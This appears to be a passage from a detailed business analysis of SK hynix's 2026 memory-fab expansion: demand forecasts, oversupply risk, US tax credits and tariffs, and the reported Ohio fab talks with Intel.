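SK hynix supported the August decision with a forecast by the market researcher Omdia that world demand for DRAM and for NAND would each grow by an average of 19 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. Song gives no unit, but the forecast almost certainly measures the amount of memory, which the industry counts in bits. If it measured dollars, DRAM sales would grow by a factor of about 2.4, from about $154 billion in 2025 to about $370 billion in 2030. Makers sold $347 billion of DRAM in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, so annual sales would have to fall by about half from that pace to match the forecast, which would not support a decision to build two fabs.

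Chey forecast that demand would grow by at least 50 to 60 percent in 2027. At Omdia's rate, demand would take two and a half years to grow by 55 percent. A five-year average can include one exceptional year, but the gap between the two forecasts is still significant.

SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, gave a much lower figure than Chey did. On the October earnings call, Kim said he expected demand in 2027 to grow by around 25 percent for DRAM and somewhat less than 20 percent for NAND. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, described this as the growth the market could achieve, which suggests that Kim was counting only the demand makers could supply. On the same call, the company said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could deliver. Chey was probably estimating how much memory customers want to buy, while Kim was estimating how much they will get. If customers want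 55 percent more memory than in 2026 and receive 25 percent more, they will get about four fifths of what they want.

The difference affects the new fabs most after 2027. If Chey and Omdia are both right, demand will grow by 19 percent in 2026 and 55 percent in 2027, reaching 1.84 times its 2025 level. It would then need to grow by only about 9 percent a year to reach Omdia's figure of 2.4 times in 2030. If SK hynix filled Y1 and built nothing else, its wafer capacity would grow by about 12 percent a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and newer processes would add more bits per wafer. Demand growth could therefore slow after an exceptional 2027, just as the new fabs opened.

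### The risk of a glut

Samsung and Micron are expanding on a similar schedule. Samsung started the main construction of P5, its next memory fab at Pyeongtaek, in July 2026, about six months ahead of plan, according to a Korean magazine cited in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). It had planned to build P5 and a neighbouring fab one after the other in 2028 and 2029, but decided to build them in parallel after a request from the government. Together, the two could match the output of its four existing Pyeongtaek fabs. Samsung also brought forward the completion of six more fabs at its own Yongin site from 2047 to 2040.

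Micron told investors in December 2025 that its first new fab in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027 and that a second would be running by the end of 2028. Its New York site would begin production in 2030. Most of the three makers' new capacity is therefore likely to arrive between 2028 and 2031.

Memory makers can together build too much capacity even if each one's plan looks reasonable by itself. Suppose they all expect the market to grow by 40 percent in two years, and each builds enough to also raise its market share by a tenth, as SK hynix would by going from 29 to 32 percent. They cannot all gain share, and total supply would grow by 54 percent, exceeding demand by 10 percent even if the forecast was right. With the short-run elasticity of 0.3 used earlier, the price would fall by about 27 percent. If demand grew by only 20 percent, supply would exceed it by 28 percent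 and the price would fall by more than half.

Song Hyun-jong, a president at SK hynix, told investors in July that the risk of a glut was limited because the company was expanding on the basis of long-term agreements. By October it had signed these agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, with an agreed price range and deposits that make it costly for a buyer to withdraw. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reported that the company described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. But that description included amounts still under negotiation, and the signed agreements covered only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

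The company's other safeguard is to build the plants before equipping them. It told investors in October that it would put up the shells early, open the clean rooms in stages and bring in machines only as demand required, according to 권. The shell takes the longest and the machines cost the most, so if demand weakens, SK hynix can leave a hall empty and lose only the cost of the building. If demand stays strong, it can start production within months, instead of the roughly three years a new site would need.

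SK hynix also argued that more fabs do not bring a proportional increase in supply, because HBM needs so many wafers and each new process adds less output than the last. This argument is weaker if HBM demand weakens, because makers could then move wafers back to ordinary DRAM and get more bits from each, which would add to a glut even without new machines.

Empty fab shells protect the industry from oversupply only if the makers do not all equip them at the same time. A severe shortage in 2027 could lead all three makers to order machines together, as they did in earlier cycles. SK hynix wants to keep about half of its capacity under contract after 2028 as well, but it will equip most of its new fabs in the years for which it has the fewest signed orders.

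## The case for and against a US plant, August 2026

On 13 August 2026, six days after SK hynix's board approved two more fabs in South Korea, CNBC released an interview with Chey. He said he was willing to build a memory fab in the United States but was having trouble finding a suitable site. He had spent more than a month studying locations, according to The Next Web's *SK Hynix is spending $720bn as its shares fall by half*.

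This was described as the first time the company had publicly raised the possibility of a US wafer fab, although Chey had told the same channel much the same on 10 July. His conditions in July were water, power, land, workers and suppliers. In August he also wanted subsidies and incentives from the US government, according to Financial News' *Chey Tae-won Says He Is Reviewing Semiconductor Plant Construction* (2026). He said that 600 to 700 companies supply materials, chemicals and services to a large memory fab, and that much of this network would have to move too.

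Chey argued for more plants by forecasting that memory demand could reach four or five times its current level in ten years. He said even the plan to double production capacity within five years might not be enough. But demand that quadruples in ten years doubles every five, so the plan already matches the lower end of his forecast, and newer processes will add more memory per wafer. By his numbers, SK hynix needs a US fab mainly to make up for the existing shortage or for delays at its Korean sites.

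He also told CNBC that the memory cycle would continue but become much longer. Investors were less confident, and The Next Web noted that SK hynix's shares had fallen by about half since June, although the company had just reported record profits.

### The costs that are twice as high

According to 고, Chey said that building a fab in South Korea costs about half as much as in the United States. He cited the price of land, electricity and water, and difficult permits. 조 (2026) wrote in *SK하이닉스 美 전공정 팹 검토* that construction costs in the United States are "nearly double" those in South Korea, and listed the cost of power and water and strict regulation as further obstacles.

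All of these reasons concern the site and the building. But most of a fab's cost is machines, which come from a few companies in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan and cost much the same anywhere. Recall's *Inside SK Hynix* (2026), a summary of CNBC's film about the company, puts the price of the most advanced lithography machine at $400 million. Installing one may still cost more in the United States, because electricians and pipefitters do much of the work.

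At M17, the new NAND fab at Cheongju, the approved money is about a quarter of the planned total and apparently mostly for the building. If the building is roughly a quarter of a fab's cost, and it costs twice as much in the United States while the machines cost the same, the whole fab would cost only about 25 percent more there than in South Korea.

SK hynix could afford the extra cost of building in the US, since it approved less than two months of its recent operating profit for Y2, its second Yongin fab. But expensive electricity, water and labour would also raise the cost of every wafer a US fab made.

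### The US tax credit and its deadline

The largest subsidy open to a new US fab is the advanced manufacturing investment credit, in section 48D of the US tax code. It equals 35 percent of a company's qualified investment in a chip plant, according to the legal text in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*. The rate was 25 percent until Congress raised it for property that companies put into service after 2025, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*.

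"Qualified investment" is the tax basis of the property, which is roughly what the company paid for it. A company claims the credit for the year in which it puts the property into service, according to Athena Tax's *§48D — Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, so it has to pay for construction first. The property must be tangible and lose value with use. Baker Tilly's *Final regulation advanced manufacturing investment credit* gives clean rooms and fabrication equipment as examples of qualifying property, while corporate offices generally do not qualify. Land does not qualify, nor do electricity and water bills. A company with little US tax to pay can receive the credit as a payment, which would matter to SK hynix in the years before a US fab made a profit.

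A company gets no credit for property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026. The IRS (2024), the US tax authority, issued the final rules for the credit in October 2024. Under those rules, construction begins when the company starts significant physical work or has incurred at least 5 percent of the total cost.

When CNBC released the interview, SK hynix had four and a half months left before the deadline. In South Korea, the company allows six to eleven months between board approval and the start of construction, even on land it already has. A new American site would probably miss the deadline unless SK hynix committed a large sum early. The deadline would be easier to meet at a site where work was already under way. By September, SK hynix was in talks with Intel about making memory in the United States, according to CNA's *SK Hynix in talks with Intel about deal to make memory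 chips* (2026).

Counting only the building, a US plant would still cost more after the credit. If a building costs 100 in South Korea and 200 in the United States, a 35 percent credit on the full US cost is worth 70, so the US building still costs 130.

The result for a whole fab is different because the US credit also covers the machines. South Korea also has a credit for investment in chip production, which its parliament raised to 20 percent for large companies in 2025. The table assumes that the Korean credit covers only machines and that everything in the US fab qualifies for the US credit.

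| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 25 | 50 |
| Machines | 75 | 75 |
| Total before credits | 100 | 125 |
| Tax credit | 15 | 44 |
| Total after credits | 85 | 81 |

On these assumptions, the US fab costs slightly less than the Korean one. If SK hynix missed the deadline for starting construction, the US fab would cost 125 and the Korean one 85, a difference of 47 percent. If Chey meant that a complete fab costs twice as much, machines included, the US fab would cost 130 even with the credit. The case for a US plant depends heavily on which costs his "half" covered and on whether construction began in time.

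Besides a tax credit, South Korea has a support package for its chip industry worth at least $22 billion, Edaily reported, and some of that money helps provide infrastructure at Yongin. A company that takes the US credit may have to repay it if it substantially expands its chip production in China within ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. This condition matters to SK hynix because it has three fabs in China.

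### Chip tariffs and the talks with South Korea

Lutnick threatened a 100 percent tariff in January, but the US had not set a final tariff on memory by late August. 권 reported on 28 August that the US government was considering high tariffs on chips and on products that contain them, such as laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers. Officials were also discussing lower tariffs for companies that invest in US chip production. They had not settled the rates, and people in the industry thought it too early to judge the effect.

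Including servers in the tariff would matter a great deal to SK hynix, because it would cover HBM that a tariff on memory chips alone would miss. Plants in Asia, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, package much of the company's HBM with AI processors, and American companies import it inside finished equipment.

A January 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan shows how tariff relief could work. While a Taiwanese company builds a US chip plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times. If SK hynix got the same terms for a US fab that processed 60,000 wafers a month, about as many as one clean room at Yongin, it could import the chips from 150,000 wafers a month without paying the tariff during construction, and from 90,000 a month afterwards. The larger amount is almost a quarter of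 what its fabs will produce once M15X is at full capacity.

South Korea had no such formula for its chipmakers, but the subject had come up in its trade talks. Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, met Lutnick on two consecutive days in August and flew back to the United States on 1 September, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성·SK하이닉스 美 투자 늘리는데…정작 '지을 사람'이 없다*. A week later, Wang (2026), in *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*, reported that the two governments were discussing Korean chip investment as part of wider negotiations, which tied the companies' decisions more closely to tariff policy.

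The same talks covered the $200 billion that South Korea had promised to invest in the United States under a trade agreement. The two countries were close to choosing the first project, according to *US chip investment push puts ownership at center* (Wang, 2026). Some of that money could reduce what SK hynix had to pay for a plant, but the company might then have to share ownership.

It was also unclear how much credit SK hynix would get for the packaging plant it was already building in Indiana. If packaging counted as chip production, the company might get relief without making any wafers in the United States.

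### The packaging plant in Indiana

SK hynix announced the Indiana plant in April 2024, choosing a site in Purdue University's research park in West Lafayette. The company planned to spend $3.87 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix confirms it will bring next-gen HBM manufacturing to the US*. TechPowerUp reported that it planned to start mass production in the second half of 2028.

The company held the groundbreaking ceremony on 27 August 2026, more than two years after the announcement. By then the cost had risen to over $4 billion, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility*. Lee visited the site the day before the ceremony and found columns and tower cranes on former farmland (*160,000-Pyeong Cornfield Becomes the Heart of AI*, 2026). Full-scale work had begun in April, and the project was about 7 percent complete.

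SK hynix expects to finish the clean room in October 2028 and to start volume production in the third quarter of 2029, about a year later than it originally planned. The first product will be HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. On 26 October 2026, 권 reported that the schedule had not changed again.

The plant will turn Korean DRAM wafers into finished HBM. Lee cited industry estimates that it would use about 10 percent of the company's annual output of six million DRAM wafers, or about 600,000 a year. Around 1,000 people will work there.

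The US government finalised a grant of up to $458 million and loans of up to $500 million in December 2024, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The grant covers about 11 percent of the plant's cost. The tax credit could be worth more, because chip packaging also qualifies. It would come to $1.4 billion if all $4 billion of spending were eligible. Indiana also offered a conditional package of more than $700 million, though this figure is from memory. Together, the grant, credit and state package could pay for more than half of the plant.

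Support on that scale does not guarantee a plant. Stan (2026), in *SK Hynix breaks ground on a $4B memory packaging hub in Indiana*, draws a comparison with Intel's planned €4.6 billion packaging plant in Poland. The European Commission approved €1.7 billion of state aid for the plant, about 37 percent of the cost, but Intel suspended the project the same month and later cancelled it.

Indiana also offers the best evidence of how fast SK hynix can build in the United States. The company has allowed 30 months from the start of full-scale work to a finished clean room, compared with 22 to 24 months for its far larger Korean fabs. Lee found several differences between the Indiana and Korean projects. Korean builders often assemble precast concrete parts, while the Indiana crews build moulds and pour the concrete on site. The Indiana ground has almost no bedrock, so crews have to drive more piles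 to support heavy equipment. Local workers have little experience with advanced clean rooms, and Korean supervisors are teaching them. Some of these problems are particular to Indiana, and the company should be faster on a second project.

### Arguments for a US wafer fab

Most of the companies that buy HBM for AI are American, but about 80 percent of the world's supply comes from South Korea, according to *The HBM production map, long centered on Korea, is shifting* (Lee, 2026). A war, an earthquake or a long power failure there could stop production of AI servers within months. The Indiana plant does little to reduce that risk, because it would have to stop once it used up its stock of Korean wafers. Only fabs outside South Korea can protect buyers against a stoppage there.

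This benefit goes mainly to the United States and its AI companies. SK hynix would gain only if customers paid more for US-made chips, signed longer contracts or gave it a larger share of their orders. Customers might do so in a shortage, but SK hynix can already sell everything it makes.

Being close to customers is a better argument for packaging than for wafers. Kim Rok-ho, who heads chip research at the brokerage Hana Securities, said the benefit was how quickly SK hynix could make, test and change samples when a customer's requirements change, rather than delivering a product a day earlier, according to The Korea Herald's *Wafers will stay in Korea*. SK hynix plans a research line in Indiana where customers can test prototypes. The short distance may not help much with finished HBM stacks. As long as TSMC packages most AI processors in Taiwan, HBM from Indiana might have to cross the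 Pacific again before it reaches an American data centre.

Limited room to expand in South Korea is a better reason for a US fab. Yongin needs more water and power for its later fabs, and Chey knew of only one other place in the country, the Honam site, that might meet all his conditions. A US fab would let SK hynix expand without waiting for those two projects. Lee Jong-hwan, the engineering professor at Sangmyung University, told The Korea Herald that capacity, customer demand, government policy or supply-chain risk could justify the higher cost. Kwak said at the Indiana ceremony that SK hynix was open to any place that could provide water, power, skilled people and subsidies.

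### Arguments for keeping wafers in South Korea

Kim Rok-ho saw little economic reason to build a second production base in the United States when the one in South Korea was already competitive. A new fab takes time to raise its yield, but less when experienced engineers and suppliers are nearby. *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* (권, 2026) reported that about 100 Korean suppliers were discussing a move to West Lafayette. Even if all of them moved, they would be only about a sixth of the 600 to 700 companies Chey mentioned, and they would be choosing their sites to serve a packaging plant. American suppliers could fill part of the gap, since Micron and Intel also need chemicals, gases and spare parts.

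Another problem is that the AI boom, which makes a new memory fab attractive, also makes skilled builders harder to find in the United States. 박 reported that Samsung was struggling to find enough skilled workers to connect the machines at its plant in Taylor, Texas, and that staff from South Korea were under heavy pressure to meet the deadline. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that data-centre construction had made electricians and concrete workers scarce in Texas, and that some employers had to refill jobs three to six months after hiring.

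Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to capacity, with no shortcuts. On that schedule, a US fab that SK hynix started at the end of 2026 would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. At the pace of the Indiana project, its clean room would open in mid-2029, about when Y2's is due. The fab would do little for buyers in 2027, when Chey expected the shortage to be worst.

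Kim Yong-seok, a chair professor at Gachon University who heads its semiconductor education centre, accepted that South Korea had to respond actively to American pressure. But he told 권 that the companies should concentrate essential wafer production at home, in places such as Yongin, and limit their US plants mainly to packaging and other back-end work. This would keep jobs and technology in South Korea. The South Korean government can also require approval before a company makes advanced DRAM abroad.

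Kim's advice fits what SK hynix was already doing, but it may not satisfy Lutnick, who seemed to want wafer fabs. If the US government made tariff relief depend on wafer production, packaging plants would not be enough. The advice also serves South Korea better than it serves the company, which might earn more by accepting American subsidies.

Japan was a possible compromise for SK hynix. Chey had praised its suppliers and power supply in June. Japan also offers government subsidies, while the United States offers customers, incentives and possible tariff relief, according to Lee (2026) in *US, Japan emerge as Korean chipmakers' production bases amid AI boom*. Chey called Japan a very attractive candidate for joint production with the NAND maker Kioxia, but a Japanese fab would not protect SK hynix from US tariffs.

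A simple calculation shows the tariff needed to justify the extra cost of making wafers in the United States. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs SK hynix 24 to make in South Korea, in line with its 76 percent margin. Suppose also that making it in the United States raises the cost by half, to 36. The second column shows the same chip after a 60 percent fall in prices.

| | Price of 100 | Price of 40 |
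|---|---|---|
| Profit on a Korean chip, without a tariff | 76 | 16 |
| Profit on a US chip | 64 | 4 |
| Tariff at which the two profits are equal | 12% | 30% |

The tariff in the last row is calculated as if SK hynix pays all of it. At a price of 100, a 12 percent tariff would justify US production. But prices are that high only in a shortage, when American buyers would probably pay most of the tariff, so SK hynix would save little by avoiding it. In a glut the company would pay more of the tariff, but the US fab would earn almost nothing. Chey wants prices to fall, and a US fab that SK hynix started in 2026 would spend most of its life selling at whatever prices followed.

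## The Ohio proposal, July to December 2026

Most reports about a US memory fab for SK hynix placed it in New Albany, Ohio, where Intel has been preparing a chip complex since 2022. Between July and December 2026, the press variously described the plan as a purchase of the site, a lease of part of it, a joint venture, or a fab that SK hynix would own outright. SK hynix confirmed only that it was considering additional production sites.

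### The purchase report in July

On 22 July, a week after Chey's briefing on Jeju, the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo reported that SK hynix was trying to buy Intel's land and unfinished fab in Ohio. SK hynix replied in a stock exchange disclosure the same day that it had neither pursued nor decided on such a purchase (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix denies report it is pursuing deal for Intel's Ohio fab*). It added that it was always looking at possible investments and acquisitions.

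JoongAng had written that the purchase would go through an internal review and government approval. South Korea's industry ministry replied that it had not discussed the investment with SK hynix, 권 reported.

Both denials concerned a purchase and did not rule out other arrangements. Two days later, Wang (2026), in *Intel reportedly considers SK Hynix for Ohio fab partnership*, cited a report by the American news site Semafor that Intel was considering SK hynix as a partner to help operate the site. Semafor's claim concerned Intel's intentions, and SK hynix may have had no interest in the idea.

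### The talks with Intel in September

On 16 September Reuters reported that SK hynix was in talks with Intel about making memory in the United States. TechSpot's *SK Hynix eyes Intel's Ohio fabs for US memory production* noted that Reuters had three unnamed sources. SK hynix might lease part of the Ohio complex or form a venture with Intel and large cloud companies that wanted a secure supply of memory. The talks were exploratory, and the companies had not settled the form of a deal or the kind of memory to make, according to Jo's *SK hynix in talks with Intel over US memory production* (2026).

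SK hynix said it was reviewing options, including additional production bases, and had not made a decision. A spokesperson said the company was considering several countries and locations but did not confirm that Intel was a possible partner. Intel declined to comment on the talks but said it was still investing to prepare the site.

*The Korea Herald* ran a second article that evening, headlined *SK hynix denies US production rumors linked to Intel* (Kan, 2026). But in the article, the company said only that it had made no decision about Intel or US production. In July it had said that it was not pursuing a purchase at all. The September statement is compatible with everything Reuters reported.

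SK hynix had used almost the same words in August about a rumoured plant in Miyagi, a prefecture in northern Japan. The Korea Exchange can require a listed company to respond to a press report. A company that answers that it has decided nothing must report again later, and in the Japanese case SK hynix had until 18 September, according to 권. Miyagi's governor said the prefecture had contacted several chip companies but knew of no such plan. SK hynix says that nothing is decided about projects at very different stages, so that reply is weak evidence that a project exists.

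### The 30 November report and the 1 December filing

The most specific report came on 30 November from Maeil Business, a Korean business newspaper. According to IT之家's *传SK海力士拟于英特尔美国俄亥俄园区建设全资DRAM内存晶圆厂，年内动工* (2026), the newspaper reported that SK hynix planned to build and fully own a DRAM fab on Intel's New Albany campus. Construction would start before the end of 2026 so that the fab could qualify for the US tax credit. SK hynix was working out the details with the South Korean government because the project would take protected technology abroad. It was unclear how the company would obtain the right to use Intel's land.

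The Korea Exchange asked for an explanation, and SK hynix replied on 1 December that it was reviewing various ways to strengthen its memory business but was not pursuing a construction start on an Ohio DRAM fab within the year. *SK하이닉스 “美 D램 공장 연내 착공 추진 사실 없어* (이데일리, 2026) and *SK하이닉스, 美 오하이오 D램 공장 연내 착공설 부인* (심, 2026) both reported this as a denial. *SK hynix Keeps Proposed Ohio DRAM Plant Decision Open as 2026 Ends* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the filing more mildly, as a statement that the company had made no final decision.

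The Korean accounts contain the firmer statement, but it rules out only a start in December and leaves open a start in 2027. It is credible because the exchange can penalise a company that denies a plan and carries it out soon afterwards.

If construction started in 2027, the plant would not qualify for the tax credit unless SK hynix had incurred 5 percent of the cost by the end of 2026. For a $20 billion fab, that is $1 billion, or a little over two days of SK hynix's operating profit at its second-quarter rate. None of the reports mentions such spending, and the company would be very unlikely to commit the money without a right to the land.

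### The cancelled plan for New York

SK hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm, which makes data-centre drives, had meanwhile been planning two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, an investment that could eventually have grown to $100 billion. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Solidigm had dropped the plan. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul confirmed the decision, according to *SK하이닉스, 美 60조원 낸드 공장 계획 철회* (김, 2026). SK hynix said only that Solidigm was reviewing various options and had no firm plan.

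SK hynix wanted US export licences for American machines to expand its NAND plant in Dalian, China, and had made them a condition of building in New York. 이데일리's *SK하이닉스, 美 60조 규모 낸드공장 접나…뉴욕주 "트럼프 탓* (2026) gave the delay in granting the licences as the main cause of the withdrawal. Governor Hochul's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear the way for the investment, but Hochul is a Democrat and had a political reason to do so.

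The end of the New York plan suggests that SK hynix was willing to give up a US fab, despite the tariff threat, when it did not get what it wanted in return. That plan was for NAND, so the outcome in Ohio could be different. The same licences could become a condition in Ohio, though no report has made that connection.

### Intel's site in New Albany

Intel announced the Ohio complex in January 2022. It planned to spend more than $20 billion on two fabs, on a site of about 1,000 acres with room for eight, and to start production in 2025. Sales then fell, and Intel had too few outside customers to justify the spending. TechSpot reported that, under the schedule Intel published in 2025, the first fab would be complete in 2030 and start operating in 2030 or 2031. The second would be complete in 2031 and start production in 2032.

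Intel designed both fabs for logic chips, the processors that calculate, as opposed to memory. A memory maker could still use much of what is there:

- **Land.** The campus is large, level and already set aside for chip production. SK hynix could add fabs later, as it is doing at Yongin.
- **Power and water.** These are the conditions Chey mentioned most often. The state and local authorities planned roads, water supply and wastewater treatment around Intel's needs. New Albany also has many data centres, and from 2023 the local electricity company stopped accepting new ones in central Ohio for more than two years, so power already reserved for a chip plant is valuable.
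- **Permits.** Intel has permits for building and for emissions to the air. A DRAM fab uses a different mix of gases and chemicals, so SK hynix would probably have to change some of them.
- **Shells.** Intel's contractors have finished much of the underground work and started on the structure above it. A clean room for logic is similar to one for DRAM, but SK hynix builds to its own floor plan, and its Yongin fabs are much taller than Intel's.

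A memory fab would need different machines from a logic fab. A DRAM cell stores its charge in a very tall, narrow capacitor, so a memory fab needs a lot of equipment for etching deep holes and coating their walls. A logic chip has many more layers of metal wiring, which require other machines. Since machines make up most of a fab's cost, a half-finished logic building mainly saves a memory maker time, and saves less money than it may appear to.

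Ohio also lacks experienced fab workers. Intel's operating American fabs are in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico, so SK hynix could not recruit from one nearby. Chey said a memory fab needs 600 to 700 suppliers. Few of them had a reason to move to Ohio while Intel kept postponing production.

One advantage of a plant in Ohio is that it could supply SK hynix's own plant in Indiana, roughly 400 kilometres away by road. The Indiana plant needs an estimated 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month, slightly less than one clean room of the Yongin type can process. One such clean room in Ohio could therefore keep the Indiana plant running if shipments from South Korea stopped, provided it made the right kind of DRAM.

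Intel needs a partner more than SK hynix needs this site. A tenant would bring in money while Intel waits for logic customers. The US government also has an interest, since it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025 and wants more memory made in the country. SK hynix could use Intel's need and the government's interest as leverage when negotiating rent and incentives.

In an earlier deal between the two companies, Intel agreed in 2020 to sell SK hynix its NAND business, including the Dalian plant, for $9 billion. That business became Solidigm. The companies did not complete the sale until March 2025, partly because they had agreed to transfer the business in two stages.

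### South Korea's rule on national core technologies

South Korea's industry ministry keeps a list of "national core technologies" under a law against the loss of industrial technology, in force since 2007. Transferring these technologies abroad could seriously harm the country's security or economy. For DRAM, the list covers the design and production of chips of the 30-nanometre class and below. The number refers to a generation of production process, and smaller means newer. SK hynix's current DRAM is well below 20 nanometres, so the list would cover any product worth making in a new Ohio fab.

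A company that developed the technology with government research money needs the industry minister's approval before taking it abroad. A company that used its own money has to notify the minister, who can still forbid or stop the transfer if it threatens national security. The minister chairs a committee of officials and outside experts that examines important cases.

EconoTimes wrote that SK hynix would need approval for some DRAM technologies. In September, the ministry said only that an investment involving core technology would need a review under the law, according to TechSpot. The difference could matter because the minister would need stronger grounds to stop a project that requires only notification.

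The law's enforcement decree gives the ministry 45 days to answer an application, not counting time spent on technical examination. Earlier cases took between one and five months. Samsung asked in December 2011 to make advanced NAND in Xi'an, China, and the government agreed in early January 2012. LG Display, which makes screens, applied in July 2017 to produce large OLED panels in Guangzhou. It received approval in late December on condition that it strengthen security and use more Korean equipment.

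SK hynix already makes DRAM abroad. Its fab in Wuxi, China, has operated since 2006, before the law took effect, and once made half of the company's DRAM, according to TechPowerUp. The company spent 950 billion won enlarging the clean room there between 2017 and 2019. It has therefore moved newer processes to a foreign plant several times since the law took effect.

The South Korean government seems unlikely to refuse the Ohio project outright. It let companies build in China, where the risk of losing technology was greater, and it was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs and investment. Its stronger objection would be that a fab in Ohio could compete for money and engineers with the ones it wants in Honam. It might therefore approve the project on condition that SK hynix keeps to its plans at home.

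SK hynix could start construction before getting an answer, because the law covers the technology and not the building. But few boards would spend billions on a fab where their company might not be allowed to use its best process.

### A lease, a venture or full ownership

Reports describe three ways SK hynix could use the Ohio site but don't give the terms, so the comparison below is based on how such deals usually work. It uses the cost example from the case for a US plant, in which a US fab costs 125 before tax credits, with 50 for the building and 75 for the machines. The assumed ownership split for the venture is 40 percent for SK hynix, 20 percent for Intel and 40 percent for the cloud companies.

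| | Lease from Intel | Venture with Intel and cloud companies | Fab owned by SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the building | Intel | All partners | SK hynix |
| Who pays for the machines | SK hynix | All partners | SK hynix |
| SK hynix's share of the initial cost | 75, then rent | 50 | 125 |
| Who controls the DRAM process | SK hynix | SK hynix, through a licence to the venture | SK hynix |
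| Who gets the chips | Any customer SK hynix chooses | Mainly the cloud partners | Any customer SK hynix chooses |

A lease would save SK hynix money at the start and let it use whatever Intel has already built. But SK hynix would be installing machines worth more than the building in a place it did not own, so it would want a lease of several decades and a promise that Intel would not take the space back if demand for logic chips recovered.

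The partners in a venture would share the risk of a glut. If the fab lost 10 in a bad year, SK hynix would bear only 4 of it, compared with the whole loss in the other two arrangements, but it would keep only 20 of a 50 profit in a good year. SK hynix had plenty of cash in 2026, so it had little reason to give up profit for other companies' money. Long-term purchase commitments from the cloud companies would be worth more to it, but it was already getting these through its supply agreements without sharing ownership.

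The venture would also be the hardest to get approved by the South Korean government, because technology tends to spread to partners. Intel itself, for example, ran a NAND venture with Micron in Utah from 2006, in which the two companies developed the technology together and divided the chips in proportion to their investments. Intel later used that technology to make NAND on its own in Dalian. SK hynix could reduce this risk by running the fab with its own staff and giving the partners only money and chips, as TSMC does with its minority partners in Kumamoto.

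A venture would indirectly benefit phone makers and carmakers, the customers Chey said he was worried about, only if the cloud companies used chips from Ohio to replace some of their orders elsewhere rather than adding to them.

Full ownership, the version in the November report, would give SK hynix the most control and the simplest case to present in Seoul. It would also cost the most and leave the company with all the losses in a slump. SK hynix could still lease the land and put up its own building, which would explain why Maeil could describe the fab as wholly owned while the right to the site remained unsettled.

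### When an Ohio fab could first sell chips

Three recent projects suggest how long the work would take. SK hynix allows about 24 months in South Korea and 30 in Indiana to get from the start of construction to the clean room. A wafer fab would then need another six to eight months to finish its first wafers.

Micron's new fab in Idaho is the closest comparison, because it is a DRAM fab in the United States. Micron started construction in October 2023 and expected the first wafers in mid-2027, about 44 months later. But it built much of the fab during and just after the slump, when it had no reason to hurry, so SK hynix could probably be faster.

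The table gives the date of the first sales, three months after the first finished wafers to allow for packaging, testing and the first customers' approval. Output would still be small at that point.

| Pace of construction | Start at the end of 2026 | Start in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix in South Korea | October to December 2029 | April to June 2030 |
| SK hynix in Indiana | April to June 2030 | October to December 2030 |
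| Micron in Idaho | end of 2030 | mid-2031 |

After the 1 December filing, the right-hand column is more realistic, but even that assumes SK hynix settles the land, partners and approval within about six months. The middle row is the best single estimate because it reflects the company's experience with American builders. On that basis, the first Ohio chips would go on sale in late 2030.

Samsung's schedule in Texas points to a similar date. Samsung planned to start its second fab at Taylor in late 2026 and begin mass production in 2030, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. Samsung already has a workforce and suppliers there, which SK hynix would not have in Ohio.

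Using Intel's unfinished building might save as much as a year if its layout suited DRAM. A first sale in late 2029 would then be possible even with a start in mid-2027. If SK hynix had to redesign the structure, using it might save no time.

Kwak predicted in August that the shortage would last through the end of 2030, according to Reuters. If it does, an Ohio fab built at the same pace as the Indiana plant would sell its first chips in the last months of the shortage and reach full output after it ended.

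## Prices, devices and lawsuits, July to December 2026

Memory prices kept rising after Chey said on Jeju that they should fall, but more slowly each quarter. DRAM contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and were heading for a rise of about 20 percent in the fourth, according to press estimates that TrendForce cited in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

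### Contract prices after July

On 7 July, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers were signalling price increases of about 30 percent for the third quarter, and more for server modules and data-centre drives, though some buyers had hoped for a summer pause. TrendForce forecast a rise of only 13 to 18 percent for server DRAM because long-term agreements capped prices.

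Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent that quarter. If every buyer had paid 40 percent more, the makers would have shipped 11 percent less memory, which is unlikely because newer processes and SK hynix's M15X fab were adding output. The 40 percent figure probably describes buyers without a price ceiling. HBM prices did not rise steeply, which also lowered the average price increase.

TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter prices would rise 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for NAND, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported TrendForce's November forecasts for each quarter of 2027. The last column of the table compounds the midpoints.

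| Quarter | Forecast change in ordinary DRAM prices | Price level (Q3 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 113 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 121 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | 128 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 131 |
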